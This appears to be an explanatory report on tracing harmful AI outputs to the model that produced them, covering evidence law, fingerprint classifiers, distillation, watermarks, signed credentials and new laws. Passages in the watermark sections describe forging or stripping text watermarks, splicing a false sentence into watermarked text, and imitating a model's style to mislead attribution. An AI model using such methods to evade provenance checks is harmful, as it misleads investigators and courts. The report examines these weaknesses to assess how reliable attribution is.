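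Of the three, only the company's log is likely to identify the exact version, and it may also contain the hidden instructions and the results of safety filters. The type of certificate affects what the log can prove. In *United States v. Browne*, prosecutors offered Facebook chats between a defendant and three victims as Facebook's business records. The appeals court accepted Facebook's certificate as proof that messages had passed between particular accounts at particular times, but not as proof of what the messages said, because Facebook neither checks nor relies on the content of users' chats. An AI provider could make the same point about its customers' conversations. The claimant should therefore also ask for a certificate under 902(13), stating that the system accurately records the text of each request and reply.

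He may need neither certificate if the company hands over the log in the lawsuit, since many courts treat a party's production of a document from its own files as evidence that the document is genuine. Under English civil procedure, a party who receives a document through disclosure, the equivalent of discovery, is even taken to admit that it is authentic unless they give notice that they want it proved at trial.

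Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, which limits what prosecutors can prove with a certificate. Courts have allowed certificates that only authenticate a record, but the 2016 article warns that a statement interpreting the record may count as testimony. A prosecutor could use a certificate to show that a page came from the provider's log, but would probably have to call an engineer to explain that an abbreviation in the seventh column means a particular model version.

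### Getting hold of the log

Under US law, a company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps, and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that deletes logs on schedule before anyone complains has usually done nothing wrong, so an injured person's first step is to send a letter telling the company to keep its records. After suing, the claimant can demand relevant records from a defendant through discovery and from anyone else by subpoena, as long as the burden is proportionate.

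The copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York has tested these powers on a large scale. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The parties later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September, and Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had flagged.

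In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes how she refused to reconsider on 2 December, and how the court overruled OpenAI's objection and affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. Wang found the logs relevant and the request proportionate, and considered that anonymisation and a protective order dealt with the privacy concerns. In the same litigation, she refused to make the Times hand over logs of its own use of AI, because they were not relevant to the central issue and checking more than 80,000 entries for legally privileged material would have taken over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million.

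Susskind concludes that courts are treating AI records like any other electronic records. This is encouraging for someone injured by a chatbot, because asking for the chats from one account is a far smaller request than asking for 20 million. The sample of 20 million chats would not help that person, though, because OpenAI had to remove the details that connect a chat to a user.

The procedure is weakest in cases like the lender's, where the accountant has to trace the provider through other companies. He can write to the lender on the day he learns of the false statement, but he can't identify the reseller until the lender answers, or the provider until the reseller answers. Each answer may take weeks or require a court order. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted most API requests and replies after about 30 days. A provider that has never heard of the accountant has no reason to expect a lawsuit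 and can keep deleting its records.

### What the harm suits plead

Attribution has not been the central dispute in the best-known suits over harm to users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself quoted months of ChatGPT conversations that they had found on his phone. They had to name the model, GPT-4o, because they claimed in part that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing before launching it in May 2024. Families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI that November, also focused on GPT-4o. The plaintiffs did not need a statistical test or special access to OpenAI's systems to make these claims.

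Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. Her complaint focused on the Character.AI app, the characters her son had talked to and how the company had designed them. She had little need to specify a version, because she was challenging the design of the whole service and the same company ran the app and the model behind it.

Neither company's defence relied on claiming that another model had written the words. In its answer to the Raines in November 2025, OpenAI argued that the boy had misused ChatGPT and that the quotations left out important context. It gave the court fuller transcripts and pointed out that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A defendant that relies on the transcripts can hardly deny that they are genuine. Character Technologies argued early on that its chatbot's output was protected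 speech. Its not disputing authorship at that stage is weaker evidence, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The company agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before any trial.

These cases are good evidence that existing procedure works when someone has used a company's own app through an account and the chats survive. They are also the cases most likely to reach a court, because a person who cannot tell which company's model hurt them is much less likely to find a lawyer willing to sue a developer. The lack of disputes over attribution is therefore weak evidence that existing procedure also works for chains like the lender's.

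### Proposed Rule 901(c)

A company might still claim that the user invented the chat. The Advisory Committee's draft Rule 901(c) covers some of these claims. Under the May 2026 version, a party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough to meet that burden, because people can honestly mistake a deepfake for the real thing. The test would also apply to self-authenticating items under Rule 902, and the party alleging fabrication would normally have to give notice before trial.

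In a dispute over a chat, the company could often settle the question by using its log to show that the account contained no such conversation. If it had deleted the log, it would probably struggle to make even the initial showing, and the jury would see the screenshot. The draft also omits the easiest forgery, which anyone can make by editing the text of a web page with an ordinary browser's built-in tools and taking a screenshot. This involves no generative AI, so the usual low threshold would apply.

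The Committee has held the draft back mainly because it has found few cases that need it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed said they had dealt with a deepfake issue. The Committee was also not convinced that the existing rules were inadequate. *Amyda* supports this view. The defence lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had tampered with the video in the case, and the Iowa court dealt with the argument under ordinary rules. The Committee wants a finished text ready in case the problem grows. It planned to consult technical experts in the autumn of 2026, but in November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

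Grimm, who wrote the *Lorraine* opinion, is among the critics. After retiring as a judge, he and the computer science professor Maura Grossman proposed an early version of Rule 901(c). He told Law360 for *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that forged evidence is old, but there was "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), an article abstract on Legal Theory Blog, raises a more basic objection, that the federal rules leave authenticity to judges and juries and so assume that people can tell real media from synthetic media, or at least notice when they cannot.

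If that assumption is wrong, the survey is weak support for waiting. It counts only cases where someone raised a suspicion, so it would miss a forgery that fooled everyone. The critics are thinking mainly of audio and video, but a chat gives jurors even fewer clues, because typed text has no odd shadows or unnatural voice and a forged screenshot can look exactly like a real one.

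## The view that an output can identify the model that made it

Sometimes an investigator has only the output, because the log is gone or nobody knows which company to ask for it. Some researchers think the output can be enough to identify the model. Models trained on different data and in different ways tend to use different words and lay out their answers differently, and a statistical test can detect these differences. Researchers call such traits a fingerprint if nobody put them there on purpose.

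Investigators can run a fingerprint test without the company's cooperation and use it to check the company's records, as in Parikh's audit, where an endpoint sold as Llama gave answers that matched Gemma's. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the test may provide the only evidence, because no provider received the request.

The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that infer the source afterwards from methods that look for marks added beforehand, such as watermarks. Inference works on any existing model but gives only a probability. The survey's formula calculates how probable the output *y* would be under each candidate model, P(*y* | model), and picks the candidate with the highest value, so it always selects a model, even if none of the candidates wrote the text.

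### How a classifier learns to tell models apart

Because the developers of the best-known models keep the weights private, outsiders usually can't calculate that probability directly. They can instead train a classifier, a program that receives many texts, each labelled with the model that wrote it, and learns which traits go with each model.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written an answer. They collected answers to 799 prompts and tested each classifier only on prompts it had not seen in training. They tested four groups of traits, separately and together, and then repeated the test on disguised texts. To disguise a text, they had a language model paraphrase all of it. They then cut words from the beginning and end and removed formatting, capitals and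 punctuation. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Traits | What the classifier measures | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on disguised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Length, headings, lists, punctuation, repetition | 52% | 23% |
| Grammar | Variety of vocabulary, sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 61% | 42% |
| Word choice | How often particular words, word pairs and short runs of letters occur | 80% | 54% |
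| Meaning | A list of numbers, computed by another model, that represents what the text says | 66% | 42% |
| All four | | 81% | 56% |

Word choice alone does almost as well as all four groups together. The disguised texts still carry a good deal of information about their source, which is the study's best evidence for this view. But the test is right only 56% of the time, even with just eight candidates.

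Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. When Modarres and colleagues tried a classifier on new prompts, it was right for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but for only 36% of rewrites and 39% of texts that combined sources. Rewriting and combining sources leave a model less freedom in what to write. The lender's assistant may also have had little freedom, if it was answering from retrieved documents. Its answer was only a few lines long, and short texts are hard to attribute. On 50-word excerpts from a disguised text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%, depending on which part of the text the excerpt came from. A fingerprint test would probably be of little use to the accountant.

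Closely related models are much harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the classifier using all four groups of traits was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, varying the strength of the change in small steps. The stronger the change, the easier it was to tell the fine-tuned model from the original, but neighbouring steps were often barely distinguishable. A provider's update can be a similarly small change, so a classifier that easily tells Claude from Llama may be unable to tell one month's version from the next.

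### Known candidates and unknown sources

The classifiers in that study had to choose one of the eight models. This is called closed-set attribution, and it suits an investigator who knows from a contract that the lender used one of three models. It is risky when the true source may be missing from the list. Open-set attribution allows for an unknown source by including the answer "none of these" or by using no list.

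In an experiment on human authors, a list of candidates improved attribution but ruled out the right answer whenever the true author was not on it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 who had written each of 2,000 anonymous peer reviews for a machine learning conference. It was right 55% of the time without a list and 76% of the time when it had to choose from 3,672 listed reviewers. But reviewers could opt out of the list, and about 16% of the reviews came from people who were not on it.

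Their experiment on AI authors used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, with about 75 texts per model. Five recent models read one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and named the lab and exact model they judged most likely to have written it.

| Model doing the naming | Right lab: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right lab: texts from eight other labs | Right exact model: all texts |
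|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three results for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are remarkably good, given that the models had only one text and no list of candidates. They are less useful to an investigator than they look, because they measure accuracy only on texts already known to come from those labs. The models often attributed texts from the other eight labs to one of these three, so if Opus 5.5 answers "Anthropic", the text may well come from Anthropic, but it may also come from a lab whose style Opus 5.5 doesn't recognise.

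The results for exact models are much worse. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. Desai and colleagues think much of this happens because a model learns to recognise a style from its training data, which can contain little or nothing written by a model that came out later. Unfortunately, the newest models are often the ones in use when harm occurs.

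One advantage of these tests over an ordinary classifier is that the model can give reasons a person can check. The three best performers gave similar descriptions of the big labs' models. In these descriptions, GPT hedges its claims, uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude puts spaces around its dashes and tends to end quietly, while Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks and invents named sources in news articles. But a website can easily change quotation marks and dashes when it displays an answer, and a forger can copy them.

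Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell AI writing from human writing, and the models did this much better than they named the exact model. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of wholly AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts written by people, a false positive rate of 0.01%. But the text gives little help in identifying the person who used the AI. The models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the published peer reviews that a commercial detector had labelled as AI-generated, while Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the remaining reviews.

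### When a new version appears

Developers release new versions every few months, so a classifier soon has to classify texts from versions it wasn't trained on. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, measured how much this matters for five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They trained a method called ATLAS on one version from each family, then tested it on three later versions.

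ATLAS comes closer to Pang's formula than an ordinary classifier does. It starts with an open-weight language model and trains a small add-on for each family to predict how that family writes. Given a new text, it compares how probable each word fragment would be for each family. It limits how much any single fragment can count, so that one rare word can't decide the result. It then attributes the text to the family with the highest average score.

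ATLAS identified the correct model family for 99.7% of texts from model versions it was trained on. Accuracy fell to 84.3% for texts from later versions, and to 74.3% when those texts were also of a new type, such as patent abstracts, and followed new instructions. With the original versions, new text types and instructions lowered accuracy only to 98%. The best of nine other methods reached 72% on later versions, and 65% when the text types and instructions were also new.

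The errors were also very uneven. ATLAS attributed 32.5% of texts from later Gemini versions and 13.7% of texts from later GPT versions to Claude. When the type of text and the instructions also changed, these shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%, so ATLAS was more likely to attribute a Gemini text to Claude than to Gemini. It rarely misattributed Claude's own texts. If an investigator used ATLAS under these conditions on equal numbers of texts from the three families, more than 40% of the texts it attributed to Claude would come from Google's or OpenAI's models.

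This seems to conflict with the results of Desai and colleagues, in which Opus 5.5 named the right lab even for two models released after it. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that Opus 5.5 had seen writing from many versions of each lab's models, while ATLAS had seen only one version per family. If so, training on more versions would help, but not with an unreleased model like the one behind most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. If Anthropic were accused on the basis of such a test, it could reasonably ask which versions of its competitors' models were used to develop the test.

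### Models that learn from other models

A developer can train one model on the outputs of another, a process called distillation. The student model picks up some of the teacher's style along with its abilities, so a fingerprint test may wrongly attribute the student's text to the teacher.

Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on six public models whose makers say which teacher model they distilled. For each of the six, ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts to the right teacher's family. This is good evidence on whether a company copied a competitor's model, but a serious problem for deciding who should answer for a harmful text, because the teacher's developer did not write the text and may have opposed the copying.

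The same thing may be happening with some of the most widely used open-weight models. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the three best-performing models attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling its models. The wrong answers do not prove the accusation, because a model that doesn't recognise a style may name a famous model by default. After examining the reasons given, Desai and colleagues concluded that this had happened with most open-weight models whose texts were attributed to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, because their texts showed several of Claude's traits that were much rarer in earlier models from the same companies.

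However, classifiers can often tell a student from its teacher. Those trained by Modarres and colleagues on three teacher–student pairs were right 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time. The mistakes arise mainly when the student is missing from the list of candidates. For example, when ATLAS could choose only between GPT, Claude and Gemini, it attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. Fable 5.2, which had no list, correctly named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 77% of the model's texts.

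Letting the test reject all the candidates would not reliably solve this problem. Ko and colleagues counted the texts that the underlying model, without any add-on, explained at least as well as any of the three families did. For two models with no reported link to the three families, these were 68% and 75% of texts, so the rule would have worked fairly well. For seven recent models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, none of which was on the list of candidates, the share was never more than 0.4%, so nearly every text would still have been attributed to the wrong company. These seven are also more plausible sources in a real case than the other two, which are small and little used.

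### What the impossibility proof rules out

Cebrian and colleagues go further and argue that an investigator can't reliably identify a model from its outputs alone, however many are available. They treat a model as the set of all texts it can produce and apply a test that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold devised in 1967 to study how languages can be learned. In this test, an investigator sees an endless series of outputs from one model and guesses the source after each. Every text the model can produce appears at least once, but an adversary chooses the order. The investigator succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right.

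For some infinite collections of models, no method can always settle on the model that produced the outputs, however many outputs are available. Imagine models that can write only rows of the letter x. One can write up to one x, another up to two, and so on for every number, while one last model can write rows of any length. If the longest row so far has 1,000 x's, it could have come from the unlimited model or from the one that stops at 1,000. If a longer row appears, the same ambiguity arises at the higher limit. Cebrian and colleagues see a parallel in fine-tuning, because for any finite set of outputs from a general model, somebody could in principle make a specialised model that produces exactly those outputs.

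The difficulty disappears if there are finitely many candidates and each can produce a different set of texts. An investigator who always guesses the most limited model that could have produced everything seen so far will eventually be right. But real language models can produce almost any text with the right prompt, and they differ in how often they produce it.

For this case, Cebrian and colleagues offer a new proof that needs only two models. Both can write a row of x's of any length, but model A writes a single x with probability 3/8 and model B with probability 5/8. In general, A is more likely than B to write a row of even length. An adversary can still present every row exactly once, in order of length. The series is then the same whichever model is the source, so the investigator cannot use it to tell which one wrote the rows.

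The proof works because the adversary hides the frequencies. Cebrian and colleagues accept that an investigator who saw outputs as the model actually produced them could detect the difference over time. In their example, A writes an odd number of x's half the time and B does so five times out of six. In 60 ordinary outputs, A would produce about 30 odd rows and B about 50, so an investigator who drew the line at 40 would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Even a single x is some evidence, since it is 5/3 times as probable if B wrote it, a figure statisticians call a likelihood ratio.

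So the theorem rules out a method that is certain to find the right model in all circumstances, but not a high probability that one of a few known candidates wrote a text. The civil standard of proof requires only a probability. Still, an adversary could realistically control the evidence. Someone running a disinformation campaign can generate 100 drafts and publish the five that sound most like a competitor's model, or ask for that style directly.

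Cebrian and colleagues also point to the growing number of candidate models. From a catalogue of 359 language models and 112 datasets, they calculated that there could be more than 30,000 variants by 2025 if each open model was fine-tuned on at most one dataset, and that the number was doubling about every six months. These are possible combinations, not models known to exist. The contract with the reseller would probably exclude nearly all of them in the case of the lender's chatbot, but there may be no contract or other record to narrow the list for an anonymous social media post.

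### Images and cloned voices

Image generators leave patterns in the pixels that are too faint to see. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (Yu, Davis and Fritz, 2019) found that a classifier could tell generators apart even when they differed only in small details of their training. Later research has addressed images from unknown sources. In *WILD*, Bongini, Mandelli and colleagues (2025) published a test collection with images from ten commercial generators for training a classifier and images from ten others that are kept out of training. They also altered half of the images, as people often do before posting pictures online.

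Voice-cloning programs leave traces too, and analysts have used them to look for the source of a recording. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to stay at home. Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting voice fraud, compared the recording with samples from more than 120 speech generators. Within days, it reported that the voice was more than 99% likely to have come from the start-up ElevenLabs or from a system with similar components.

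Other evidence soon confirmed this. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the user who made the recording. In February, Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that he had made it with ElevenLabs' software and that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150. Kramer then admitted that he was behind the calls. Pindrop had identified the right tool from a recording of a phone call, without help from ElevenLabs. But one correct answer doesn't show how often the method is wrong, and the voice analysis could not have identified Kramer.

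The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, mainly because the calls had displayed a false caller number. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The jury did not have to decide which program had made the voice, because Kramer did not deny arranging the calls. He argued instead that the primary was not a real election, since the national party had not approved its date, and that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

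## The view that marks and logs must be required in advance

A fingerprint test depends on traits that a model happens to have, and a court can only order a company to hand over records that still exist. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to require companies to mark outputs and keep logs before anything goes wrong. They mainly argue that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the first to disappear, so it will survive only if someone had a duty to keep it.

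### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect short-lived evidence, such as the contents of a computer's memory, before they copy its disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-layer "order of volatility" for AI systems. The table applies this order to the lender's assistant that falsely called an accountant a convicted fraudster.

| Layer, most short-lived first | What it could show about the false sentence | How long it lasts |
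|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | The model's calculations as it wrote the sentence | Until the next calculations overwrite it, sometimes within the same request |
| Assembled context | Everything the model received: instructions, retrieved documents and the question | Usually lost with the request unless the software saves it |
| Traffic in transit | What the assistant sent to its tools and what came back | Lost unless someone is already capturing it |
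| Server memory | The state of the program that ran the assistant | Until the program overwrites it or restarts |
| Logs | The request, the reply and the model that the router picked | As long as the company keeps them, if it logs at all |
| Retrieval store | The documents the assistant could look up | Changes whenever someone adds or removes a document |
| Agent records | The tools the assistant used and what it had stored from earlier chats | Until someone deletes them, if the software makes them |
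| Weights | How each version tends to behave | Fairly stable |
| Training data and history | Whether the model could have learned the falsehood in training | The most stable layer |

The accountant can't reach any of these layers himself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the general problem a "volatility reachability inversion". Evidence near the top of the list survives only if someone was already recording it, while evidence near the bottom lasts but usually stays with the developer. So the people first affected by an incident are often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it.

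Losing the assembled context probably hurts the accountant most, because that context would show whether the assistant had retrieved a news report about another man of the same name. The training data will still exist years later, but it doesn't record what the assistant retrieved that day.

The order is a proposal modelled on a guideline for ordinary computers, and nobody has measured how long each layer lasts in practice. How long logs and agent records last depends mostly on company policy. This helps the case for legislation, because a law can require companies to keep logs for a set period, and a log can include a copy of the context. A law can't preserve the contents of a chip.

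*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines ideal attribution as a check against a ledger, a complete log of every prompt a model has received and every response it has given. Practical constraints rule out a perfect ledger, so the paper treats watermarks as a substitute. A watermark is a detectable statistical pattern deliberately added to a model's outputs.

### How a text watermark works

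The easiest text watermark to understand is the green-list scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the scheme changes how it picks each one:

1. The model calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one.
2. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green part and a red part. The split looks random and usually changes from one position to the next.
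3. The software makes the green tokens somewhat more probable. The model can still pick a red token when no green one would make sense.
4. Later, a detector with the same key recreates each split and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need access to the model.

Text by a person, or by a model without this key, should contain green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this:

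z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance deviation.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. An unmarked text would have 100 on average, so the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, so the z-score is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

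If an investigator tested a million unmarked texts, about 11 would reach this score by chance. This risk is small when testing one text that is already under suspicion for other reasons, but it is a bigger problem when searching a whole social network, where false matches might outnumber real ones.

These figures are calculated as if each token in an unmarked text were a separate coin toss. Repeated phrases break this assumption because they get the same colours each time, so a well-designed detector counts each one only once.

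A watermark is much weaker evidence in a short text. With the same 65% share of green tokens, a 60-token answer has a z-score of only 2.3, and about 10,000 in a million unmarked texts would score at least that high. The lender's assistant wrote only a few lines, so a watermark would have been weak evidence even if the detector had found one.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. As in the green-list scheme, the pattern depends on the key and the preceding words. According to Raschka, these produce a seed that is used to score each candidate token, and the software favours high-scoring candidates. It draws the candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a word the model would almost never use stays just as rare.

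Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random to the players, but someone who knows the digits can check a record of the game and work out where the moves came from.

The evidence so far is against critics who argued that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replied to the critics that quality suffers only in very short texts.

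There is less public evidence on how well detection works. Anthropic says that confidence increases with the length of the text, but its explanation gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate for Claude. A court would need both to decide how much weight to give a match.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries the watermark, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This could help in cases like the lender's, because the mark stays in the words when a reseller passes them on. It also remains if someone types out the text exactly from a screenshot.

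However, the accountant couldn't run the test himself, because Anthropic offers watermark detection only to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations. A positive result would mean that Claude had probably written or processed some of the text. According to Anthropic, it would not identify the version, the customer or the chat.

### Separate keys for providers, versions and users

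If every provider has its own watermark key, a match points to one provider. Anthropic's key, for example, cannot detect another company's watermark. A provider could also use a different key for each version or user. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) studies this for documents whose parts may carry different keys. It counts a detection as a success only if the detector also picks the right key, because the wrong key would point to the wrong user or product.

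Checking a text against more keys raises the chance of a false match. Suppose a provider gives each of a million users a key and checks one 200-token text against all of them. With the earlier threshold of 4.2, about 11 innocent users would match. To reduce the chance of any false match to about 1%, the provider would need a threshold of about 5.6. A text with 65% green tokens would need to be about 350 tokens long, or roughly 260 words, to reach that threshold.

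Keys for versions would be much easier to use. A provider with 50 versions would get a false match on only about one in 1,800 unmarked texts of 200 tokens, and the keys would reveal nothing about users. They would provide much of what version attestation requires, at least for long texts.

Images can carry a user's number more directly, as a string of ones and zeros hidden in the pixels. *TRACEMARK* (2026) addresses the case where an AI editor changes an image that is already marked. It trained the watermark and its detector on images that had passed through the editor, which improved user identification across three kinds of images and two attribution methods. Errors in reading the number can still leave the user's identity uncertain. Twenty binary digits are enough for about a million users, but if every number is in use, a single misread digit identifies somebody else. Longer numbers with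 built-in checks reduce this risk, but the image has to carry more information.

### How watermarks fail

A watermark depends on the model having a choice of words. Anthropic gives the title of Newton's *Principia* as an example of text with no such choice, since only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code also leaves few choices, so the commands that agents ran at Hugging Face would have carried little of any watermark. Six of the older Claude models may also fail to mark their text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

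Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and warns that translation or heavy paraphrasing can make it undetectable. Text without a detectable watermark may therefore still have come from Claude.

Forgers can also exploit the fact that marks survive light editing. Someone could take a long, harmless answer from Claude, insert a sentence accusing the accountant of fraud, and submit the whole text to the detector. The detector would probably report that Claude was involved, even though Claude didn't write the accusation. A more skilled forger can imitate the pattern without the key. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that they could learn enough to forge or remove green-list watermarks by sending many queries to the watermarked models. The attacks cost less than $50 and had an average success rate above 80%.

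Open-weight models are the hardest case because the watermark usually comes from the software that picks the tokens, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can replace this software. In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) put marks in the weights instead, and report that these survive fine-tuning, compression and the addition of further contributors' marks. An investigator needs the model file to read the marks, so the method can show where a seized copy of a model came from but not which model produced a text.

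### Signed credentials and chained logs

A company can also attach a signed record of a file's origin to the file. The main open standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The company's software computes a hash of the content, puts it in the record with claims such as "made with Claude", and signs the record with a private key that only the company should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the content after signing, its hash no longer matches the one in the record.

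A valid credential is good evidence that the holder of the key made those claims about that exact file, but it doesn't prove that the claims are true. A reseller that served Gemma under the name Llama could easily sign a false record too. Anthropic warns that taking a screenshot of a file, converting it or saving it again can remove the credential. Ordinary chat text has nowhere to attach one.

Hashes can also protect a log. In a chained log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes the model name in the entry for 2:15 p.m., that entry's hash changes, and so do all the hashes after it.

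A company that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate the chain, so it has to periodically give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or a regulator. If the outsider received the 3 p.m. hash that day, the company can't secretly change the 2:15 entry the following week. But the chain can't correct an entry that was false from the start or reveal a request that the software never logged.

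### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act contains the broadest set of duties, but many do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the logging rules for high-risk systems, which include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The Act calls the operator a deployer, and it calls a company that offers a system under its own name a provider, even if another company runs the underlying model, so the lender may be both.

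| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Does it require a record of the version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Same dates | No |
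| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months and report serious incidents | Same dates | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice | Not expressly |
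| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Large providers put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but not for text |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report safety incidents | 1 January 2027 | No |

Article 12, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, requires systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it doesn't mention the system's version. Reconstructing what the system did would often require a version number, so a regulator could reasonably expect one, but a company could argue that the Article doesn't demand it. Separate rules on technical documentation require the provider to state the version, but a document that describes version 3 doesn't show that version 3 answered a particular customer.

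Some systems may never have to keep such logs, even after the postponed dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The lender's assistant is probably not high-risk, because the list covers software that decides whether a person is creditworthy but probably not a chatbot that answers general questions about applications.

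Article 73 gives providers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, with shorter limits for deaths and for widespread or critical infrastructure incidents. Until they have told the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This is valuable for attribution because it could prevent an update from replacing the version that did the harm. The Omnibus left Article 73's start date unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the article probably has little practical effect until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) had given August 2026 as the expected start date.

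The marking duty in Article 50 is already in force. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. For images, audio and video, signatories generally have to use both a hidden watermark and signed metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, believes that C2PA is the only technology that currently meets the Code's metadata criteria. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, so the sentence about the accountant would probably be exempt.

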